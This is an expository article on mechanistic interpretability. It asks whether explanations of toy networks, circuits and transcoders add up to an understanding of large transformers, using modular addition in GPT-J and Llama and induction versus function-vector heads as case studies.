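# Whether understanding simplified parts of a neural network adds up to understanding the whole

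## What it takes for explanations of parts to explain a whole model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the calculations inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it produces its output. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Researchers often compare their job to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

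A large language model is too big to explain all at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had 96 layers. So researchers train a tiny network, study a few components of a large one, or replace a component with an approximation that is easier to understand. Even if each study is entirely right about its small object, the studies together may not explain the large model. Showing that they do requires further claims, each of which needs its own test.

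### A transformer as a sum

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers (tens of thousands in large models), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

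Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer. Attention heads carry information between token positions. For example, a head at the last word of "The Colosseum is in" can bring in information from the position of "Colosseum". A head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a small network of artificial neurons, then applies the same nonlinear calculation separately at each position. Roughly speaking, MLP layers transform information or supply stored facts.

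These components do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, which is what makes the design attractive to anyone who wants to study parts separately. If h(l) stands for the vector at some position after layer l, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Apply the equation layer by layer, and the final vector turns out to be the original token vector plus the output of every head and every MLP layer along the way. The model's last step multiplies that vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. Since multiplication distributes over addition, the score for "Rome" is also a sum, with one entry per component. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step in each layer. For a given input, rescaling changes the size of the entries, but they still add up.)

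Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out the consequences in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Programmers usually stack the results of a layer's heads and multiply them by a single matrix. This is equivalent to giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding the heads' outputs, so Elhage and colleagues treat heads as independent and additive. They also define virtual weights as the product of an earlier component's output weights and a later component's input weights. Virtual weights give the direct linear effect of the earlier component on the later one, however many layers lie between them.

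Although the entries themselves add up, separate explanations of them do not, because each entry depends on earlier ones. A head in layer 30 computes its entry from h(29), which contains everything that the first 29 layers contributed. A change in layer 2 can therefore change any later entry, in ways that the nonlinear steps make hard to predict. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) argues that explaining each layer, or each pair of neighbouring layers, does not explain how the steps combine across many layers, and that the number of combinations grows exponentially with depth. If a signal can pass either through or around each layer, two layers allow four routes, and 96 layers allow 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28.

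### Removing a part, or swapping its value

A feature is a pattern in a model's internal values, often a direction in the space of possible vectors, that accompanies a concept and affects what the model does with it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", for which a model may have features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Features often don't correspond to single neurons because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

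A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that carries out some behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a very small invented circuit as a teaching example, in which the model has to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" in response to the two words together.

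The simplest way to find out whether a component matters is ablation, which means removing its contribution and seeing how the output changes. Setting the neuron in this example to zero lowers the score for "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to insert the neuron's average value over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. But with either method, researchers cannot tell which information they damaged. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its internal values encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. An ablation that damages any of these will hurt the answer.

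Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal values. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the value at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that value carried information about which landmark the sentence was about. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. If the saved values come from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead, the experiment locates where the model represents the language.

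Patching can run in two directions. Copying values from a working run into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying values from the broken run into the working one tests whether the originals were necessary. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, with random words as the broken input, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because the neuron needs "Peace" as well as "Nobel". Someone who ran only the restoring test would therefore mistake the neuron for the whole circuit.

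Patching in either direction misses components that behave the same on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a sentence about which country Angela Merkel leads, paired with the same sentence about Joe Biden. Patching between the two finds the components that distinguish the politicians, but not any that make the answer a country.

### Three kinds of simplification

A toy network is a separate network, small enough to analyze completely. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. With zero layers, the model is the product of two matrices and can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, the product of matrices expands into a sum of paths from input to output, one direct and one through each attention head. Each path through a head amounts to a table of patterns of the form "A, then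 later B, so C is more likely". Together, the paths fully explain the toy network, but it shares no weights with GPT-3.

A circuit, by contrast, is part of the real model, with its original weights. Researchers gather prompts that exercise one behaviour, such as completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", and look for a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that reproduces the model's performance on those prompts. The hypothesis is that everything outside the set is irrelevant to the task, but it covers only the kinds of prompts the researchers gathered. Most circuit-finding methods also explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues report that behaviours spanning many tokens remain hard to analyse.

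A simplified copy of a component is newly trained but runs inside the original model. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with transcoders, which are sparse layers trained to reproduce the MLP layers' output from more readable features. The largest version picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they tested only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Because the copy was trained to imitate the original, there is reason to expect similar outputs, but less reason to expect that it computes them in a similar way.

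A finding about a toy network applies to the large model only by analogy. Researchers who study a circuit still have to establish what they left out, and those who study a copy have to establish how large its errors are and whether it gets its answers in the same way as the original.

### Four claims that people run together

To distinguish the possible claims, suppose a researcher trains a toy network on strings of brackets and finds an attention head that subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. When the result is above zero, the network can write a closing bracket.

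She then looks at a large model that writes computer code and finds a head that keeps the same count. This is transfer, the presence in a large model of a mechanism first found in a toy network. It would be a discovery, because the field has no clear principles for predicting when a finding in one model will hold in another, as Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. But when she ablates the head, the model's accuracy at closing brackets falls only from 98% to 96%. Unless other components compensated for its loss, the head explains very little of that accuracy, and the model relies mostly on other components, perhaps ones that have memorised common lines of code.

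Suppose instead that accuracy falls to 50%. The head then causes a large share of the behaviour, but her description of it can still be wrong. Suppose every snippet in her test set has a single pair of brackets, and the head detects only whether the most recent bracket was an opening one. Her counting rule and the real rule agree on all of those snippets. They differ on "((a)", where the count is one but the most recent bracket is a closing one.

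The failure here is one of faithfulness. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal values over some range of inputs. Explanatory faithfulness is the kind that matters for understanding a mechanism, and matching outputs do not guarantee it. For example, Ameisen and colleagues can correct their replacement model so that its outputs exactly match the original's on a given prompt, but they caution that the two may still use different mechanisms.

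Now suppose that the head does count open brackets without error, giving a count d. Suppose also that a neuron elsewhere correctly signals whether the text is inside quotation marks, where a bracket needs no partner. Its signal q is 1 inside quotation marks and 0 outside. The researcher guesses that the model's score for a closing bracket is 4d − 4q. With one open bracket, her guess matches the model, giving 4 outside quotation marks and 0 inside. But the model actually multiplies, and its score is 4d(1 − q). With three open brackets inside quotation marks, her guess gives 8 and the model gives 0, even though she understood both parts correctly.

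A fourth claim, composition, is that the separate explanations together predict what the model does. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) gives a medical example in which one part of a model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. We could understand both parts without knowing whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. Any account of how the model combines the risks is therefore a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

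Gauderis and colleagues define a stricter standard of faithfulness, under which a reader must be able to rebuild every component from its explanation to within a tolerance ε and must also know how the components connect. They argue that the behaviour of the whole model follows from explanations that meet this standard. This is true almost by definition when ε is zero, but real approximations have an ε above zero, and each layer takes the previous layer's slightly wrong output as its input. Ameisen and colleagues report that such errors can compound across layers.

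The stricter standard also assumes that the model has been divided into sensible parts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe reverse engineering as decomposition, then description, then validation, and the later steps depend on the decomposition. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that neurons and attention heads, the obvious parts to choose, often have no single meaningful role. Gauderis and colleagues warn that if the model is divided in the wrong places, every description can be correct locally but uninformative about the whole.

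A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. A circuit can account for most of a behaviour, and its description can be faithful, even if no toy network has ever contained anything like it. Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to explain in this way.

### Why start small at all

Although much can go wrong between the toy network and the large model, the toy is still worth studying, mainly because it can be analyzed fully. A researcher can check an explanation against every weight, and there is little room between input and output for a second mechanism to go unnoticed. Elhage and colleagues chose the simplest possible models for this reason, hoping to find patterns and ways of thinking that would carry over to larger ones. Some of their results do not depend on size, such as the fact that the residual stream is a sum in a transformer of any depth.

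The hope that findings about particular mechanisms will apply to other models rests on universality, the idea that different networks come to contain similar features and circuits. According to Rai and colleagues, if universality holds, findings from small models carry over to models that nobody has examined, but if it fails, researchers will have to interpret each new model more or less from scratch.

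Trott's own evidence is encouraging but narrow. He tracked heads that attend to the previous token throughout the training of Pythia models, a family of open research models. The models came in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and had different random starting points. The heads developed in strikingly similar ways across models, but earlier and more strongly in the larger ones. Their location in the network was less consistent. However, an attention pattern this simple is close to the easiest case for universality, and 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

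Elhage and colleagues called the lack of MLP layers in their toy models a major weakness, since a normal transformer has one in every layer, and they left the application to larger models for a later paper. A toy network can also mislead researchers because it performs only one task. The mechanism they find in it does not compete with the memorised phrases and partly redundant shortcuts that a model can learn from a vast body of text.

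Neel Nanda, who worked on both the 2021 framework and the patching guide, has warned against a habit he sees among theory-minded researchers. They build elegant hypotheses on toy models and write detailed research plans that never include checking whether the same thing happens in the language models they care about. He considers this a crucial mistake because real models are messy. He still guesses that lessons from toy models generalise well enough to justify a good deal of work, provided that someone tests how far each one holds.

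## Looking for a small network's method in a large model: addition

Addition is a good way to test whether a large model uses a small network's method, because researchers know in detail how some small networks add and anyone can check a large model's answers. The small networks learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

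### The Clock method

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. At first the network memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the rest right too. It must have learned a general method, and the researchers analysed its weights to find out which.

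The method, which other researchers later named the Clock, treats each number as an angle. Divide a circle into 113 equal steps of size w = 2π/113. The number a then sits at angle wa, and the network stores the coordinates of that point, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the wrap-around comes free, because a full turn ends where it began. But the network has only the coordinates, so it needs a way to get the coordinates of the sum from those of a and b. School trigonometry supplies one:

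cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The right-hand sides contain only products of stored values, which the attention heads and the MLP layer compute. For example, in one direction of the MLP layer's output, Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is very nearly 44 times the right-hand side of the first identity.

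The network must then turn a point on the circle into an answer. It gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights in its output matrix. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

But a candidate that is off by one scores 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this makes a single circle imprecise, so the network does the same calculation on several circles at once, each with its own step size, and adds up the scores. Nanda and colleagues found five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. If the circles count equally, the right answer gets 5. Each of its nearest neighbours scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97 on the five circles, for a total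 of about −2.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies improved it slightly. The explanation looks close to complete for this one network.

### Toy networks that add differently

A small change to the design produces another method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, but fixed its attention so that it always drew equally on both numbers. This took away the network's easiest means of multiplying. It still placed numbers on circles, but instead of adding angles it took the midpoint between the two points, which lies at

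cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second factor puts the midpoint on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of the line depends only on the sum. The lines for all the possible sums cut the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the method the Pizza. A network can use absolute values to work out which slice contains the midpoint, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. An MLP layer can compute absolute values easily.

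The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Its score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre of the circle, so the method cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network again solves this by using several circles. The extra factor also lets researchers tell which method a network uses. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

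They then restored attention gradually. Networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as attention grew stronger. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch, and some networks seemed to use both methods. Many used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had arranged their numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

Anyone looking for "the toy method" in a large model therefore has to decide how much detail the method includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm behind the variants. At a high enough level the Clock and the Pizza are the same, since both place numbers on circles and combine them there, but they use different operations to combine them. A large model could also place numbers on circles but combine them with a different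 operation from the toy networks, or it could use the same operation and carry it out with quite different weights.

### Why a language model would want circles

Circles can help with ordinary addition, even though ordinary sums don't wrap around, because the last digit of a sum in decimal notation is the sum modulo 10. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers (a circle of period 10), 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point, so a number's position on the circle gives its last digit.

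Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such patterns in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that they had trained further on sums. Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, tracked remainders, and slow waves tracked the rough size of the answer. To check that the model relied on both, they filtered out each in turn. Removing slow waves from the MLP layers' output cut accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, and the wrong answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, with the correct last digit. Removing fast waves from the attention heads' output cut accuracy to 78.4%, and the errors were smaller than 6.

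When they trained the same 48-layer design from scratch on sums alone, it reached 94.4% accuracy but had no fast waves. The waves in the original model had come from its earlier training on text. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this with a smaller GPT-2, which got 54% of sums right when trained from scratch and 100% when it started with number vectors from the pre-trained model. So a researcher who trained a toy network only on ordinary addition, which seems the obvious choice, would have missed the circles that modular addition reveals.

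### A line and four circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) asked whether models with no special training in arithmetic use the Clock. They tested three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Most of their detailed work is on GPT-J, whose MLP layers have a simpler design than Llama's.

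They proposed that the residual stream at the position of a number a has the form

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket contains nine values. The first is the number a itself, which increases along a straight line, and the other eight are the coordinates of one point on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. At each layer, the researchers fitted a matrix C that turns these nine values into a vector of the model's full size. They call the whole pattern a helix because a point that circles while moving steadily forward traces that shape.

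For example, in 37 + 85, the circle of period 10 places 37 at 252° and 85 at 180°, because each unit is 36°. The angles add to 432°, which is 72° after subtracting a full turn, or two units, so the last digit is 2. On the circle of period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 133.2° and 306°. They add to 79.2° after subtracting a full turn, or 22 units, so the last two digits are 22. The answer could be 22 or 122, and even a rough estimate from the linear part is enough to show that it is 122.

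The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 would be redundant if the angles were exact, since the circle of period 100 already gives both digits. But an error of 3.6° on that circle turns 22 into 23, while the same error on the circle of period 10 is only a tenth of a unit. The line is even less reliable on its own. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² of 0.997), but for answers up to 100, adding along it got fewer than 20% of sums right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

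The helix also suggests that wrong answers will often be off by 10. If we score the candidates for 37 + 85 as the toy network would, with equal weight on each of the four circles, the right answer, 122, gets 4. The candidates 121 and 123 get only 1.1, but 112 and 132 get 3.8 because they match 122 on every circle except the largest. GPT-J's wrong numbers are too low by 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by 10 in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether the model was failing to carry. If so, answers that were too low by 10 should have been more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they weren't.

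### Does the model use the helix?

A formula can fit a model's internal values without capturing anything that the model uses, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula with a variant of activation patching. In a prompt such as 12 + 85, they replaced the vector at the position of "12" with the vector that the formula gives for 37, and measured how much the score for 122 rose. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they inserted the model's real vector for 37 and two other approximations with nine terms each. One was a polynomial in a. The other came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and makes no assumptions about how the model represents numbers. The table gives the rise at the most effective layer for addition and five other tasks.

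| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real vector and clearly outperforms PCA. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting a helix, the result had no causal effect, so the helix's success is not merely due to nine terms being flexible enough to fit anything.

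In three of the other tasks (division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation), the helix does worse than PCA, so the model must use information about numbers in those tasks that the helix leaves out. The helix describes only the part of GPT-J's number representation that matters for adding and subtracting small numbers. A researcher who had tested only addition could easily have mistaken it for the whole representation.

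### Following the sum through GPT-J

The Pizza method also uses circles, so finding circles in a model does not show that it uses the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore traced how GPT-J gets from the helices for a and b to an answer. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the scores of candidate answers. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum describes the activations at the last position better than 27-dimensional PCA does.

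Only a few components do most of the addition. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching all the heads, though the MLP layers matter more to the calculation as a whole. Patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers gave 95% of the effect of patching all 28. Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the inputs of the most important neurons, about 1% of the total, with formulas made of the same lines and waves. The model kept roughly three-quarters of the accuracy it had with those neurons' real inputs.

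Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that MLP layers 14 to 18 use to turn two helices into one, which is the step that defines the Clock. They suspect that the layers use the product identities, as the toy network does. They add that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated the calculation in the toy network either, even though the products showed up in its MLP layer's output.

A helix fits Llama3.1-8B's representation of *a* well, but the helix for *a + b* has a weaker causal effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama probably uses a modified method, perhaps because its MLP layers are more elaborate, and that the Clock might be one of several methods working together. The Clock therefore explains the least about Llama, which is by far the best of the three models at addition.

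### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that none of them uses an algorithm for arithmetic. They first found a circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. The model kept 96% of its performance when they set everything outside the circuit to its average value. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for arithmetic.

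They then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One responded to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. Both rules apply to 226 − 68, and each slightly raises the score of the right answer, directly or through later layers. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the model reaches 158 because many such small increases add up. They call this a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule.

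The rules affect the model's answers. Deleting the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applies, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't collapse, because several other rules support each answer. In Pythia, deleting 25 neurons per layer that matched the rules for a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero. The weak point is the list of rules. The researchers drew it up themselves after looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that it may reflect human habits of thought. They also accepted a match if the problems that activated a neuron most overlapped with the rule's problems by more than 60%, so a neuron could count as following a rule even if many of those problems didn't fit it.

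*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but their findings partly overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers is responding to position on a circle of period 2. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 gives a rough size, as the linear part of the helix does. Nikankin and colleagues describe Zhou and colleagues' Fourier features as significant but only part of a more complex mechanism. Both accounts could be true of the same neuron.

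The disagreement is about how the model gets from the inputs to the answer. If it uses the Clock, some layer represents the sum as a separate quantity, and later layers work from that quantity however it was produced. Replacing it with a different sum should then change the answer to match. If the model instead relies on a collection of rules that each make certain answers more likely, it need not contain any such quantity.

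In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found something that looks more like separate rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to the news summary *Language model mysteries revealed*, the model does mental arithmetic along parallel paths. A review of the researchers' paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table. It is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. In 36 + 59 = 95, this feature would supply the 5, and other paths would supply the 9.

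The split between the last digit and the rest fits the circles well, but the table entry doesn't obviously fit them. On a circle of period 10, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 end at the same point, so a model that used only that point couldn't distinguish them, as a feature for 6 and 9 alone does. However, the researchers found these features with a method that favours descriptions with few features active at once, and it might break a smooth circle into separate entries. The method also captures only part of what the model computes, so other paths could be doing something more like the Clock.

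### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the replacement experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which the Clock had the weakest support. They asked it modular addition questions in everyday words, such as "what month is six months after August?", and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Llama also represents the months as points on a circle, so the toy account predicts that the model starts at August and moves six months around the circle.

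The model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, just as it would for "6+8=", and later converts 14 into February. The sum appears at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

To confirm this, they copied the sum from one kind of question to another. When they inserted the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers month questions normally. Transfers into questions about weekdays and hours also worked, but they report only a success rate of at least 40% for the three tasks together. In the other direction, inserting the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. These two numbers are the same point on any circle whose period divides 100. When Llama gave the wrong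 month, as for "twenty months after October", it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of the interventions, so in those cases the error came in converting the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, 0.2% of the neurons in the layer 18 MLP. Each group of these neurons computes the sum on a circle with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

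This is good evidence that the model doesn't add using a bag of unrelated rules, at least for Llama and small sums. It has an intermediate sum, which later layers use even when it comes from a different kind of question. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers had to exaggerate the change tenfold to steer answers by changing only the position on the circles. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation, some of which could well be done by heuristic neurons.

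### What transferred

Researchers have found the toy networks' representation, numbers on circles, in GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. The evidence for larger models is indirect. Zhou and colleagues could not look inside GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but every wrong sum they collected from those models was off by a multiple of 10. Still, no one could have predicted from the toy network which circles language models would use. The periods in language models follow decimal notation, whereas the toy network's five frequencies have no particular meaning. The toy network also has no counterpart to the linear part of the helix.

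The method partly transferred. GPT-J and Llama both combine numbers on several circles and pass the sum on to later layers, as the Clock does in outline. It is still unclear how much of their accuracy depends on this and how much on heuristics. All of these experiments used numbers that fit in a single token. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, splits numbers into digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that it must need further steps to put them together. On questions about months, where the toy method would have applied most directly, Llama uses ordinary addition instead.

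Nobody has shown that the exact implementation transferred, and there is little reason to expect it to. Toy networks trained on the same task differ in how they combine two points on a circle. Among the large models, Llama's MLP layers multiply pairs of values together, which would make the products in the Clock's identities easy to form, but GPT-J's do not. Even a complete account of how GPT-J merges two helices might therefore not hold for Llama.

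## Measuring whether a small-model mechanism drives a large model's behaviour: induction heads

Researchers disagree about which method large models use for addition, but there is little doubt that large models contain induction heads, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns that Elhage and colleagues discovered in small attention-only models. How much they contribute to those models' behaviour is still an open question. For several years, many researchers considered induction heads the main cause of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. More recent experiments suggest that other heads are responsible for most in-context learning, at least in larger models and on one common definition of the term.

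### How two heads continue a pattern

If a prompt reads "blick dax wug blick", and each made-up word is one token, the obvious continuation is "dax", because "dax" followed "blick" last time. The model can't have learned this from its training text, so it has to get the answer from the prompt. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to do this.

The first is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token into the residual stream. The vector at position 2 then encodes both the current token, "dax", and the previous one, "blick". At position 4, the induction head, which is in a later layer, attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, "blick". Only position 2 qualifies, so the head copies "dax" and raises that token's score as the next token.

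Elhage and colleagues showed how to read both steps from the weights, which combine into two matrices per head. The first, W_QK, determines where the head attends. If x_i and x_j are the vectors at two positions, written as rows, the attention from i to j depends on

x_i W_QK x_jᵀ / √d

where d is the head's dimension. A function called softmax turns these scores into proportions that add up to 1. The second matrix, W_OV, determines what the head adds to the residual stream, which is x_j W_OV for each position j, weighted by the proportions. In an induction head, W_QK gives a high score when the token at i matches the recorded preceding token at j, and W_OV raises the score of the token at j.

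A single layer can't do this because, although a first-layer head at position 4 can attend to "dax", nothing at the position of "dax" yet records which token came before it. One-layer models can only learn fixed associations between particular tokens, whereas an induction head works on any tokens, including random ones.

### The claim about in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so lower is better. A model that uses context well should have a lower loss on the later token.

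The evidence was strongest for small attention-only models. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from these models, the advantage on later tokens shrank, which is causal evidence. They also saw induction heads form during training at the same time as the advantage appeared. For large models with MLP layers, they relied on correlations such as this match in timing, but anything else that forms at the same point could also be responsible for the advantage.

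### A second kind of head

Most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". Simple copying can't produce this answer, because "late" isn't in the prompt.

Two research groups independently found attention heads whose outputs carry information about the task itself. If researchers add up the average outputs of these heads on antonym prompts and insert the total into a run with no antonym examples, the model can still produce antonyms. They call the total a function vector and the heads function-vector heads.

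Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores.

For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Call the tokens of the first copy r_1, r_2 and so on, and their repeats r′_1, r′_2 and so on. An ideal induction head at r′_i puts all its attention on r_(i+1), the token that came next the first time. The score adds up this attention over the sequence:

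S_I = Σ a(r′_i → r_(i+1))

Yin and Steinhardt averaged it over 1,000 random sequences and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

The function-vector score is a form of activation patching. They first took a head's average output, ā, over correct prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. Finally, they ran the model on the shuffled prompt p̃ with the head's output replaced by ā, and measured how much the model's output for the correct answer y increased:

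S_FV = f(p̃ with ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

They averaged this over 37 language tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, since in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing a large group of heads with high induction scores will therefore probably also remove some that carry task information.

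### Removing one kind while sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the function-vector heads for this experiment. They first removed the heads with the highest scores. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads. The difference between the two effects shrank as they removed more heads, which one would expect if the two groups increasingly overlapped.

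They then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In Pythia-6.9B, 2% is about 20 of the 1,024 heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot of damage.

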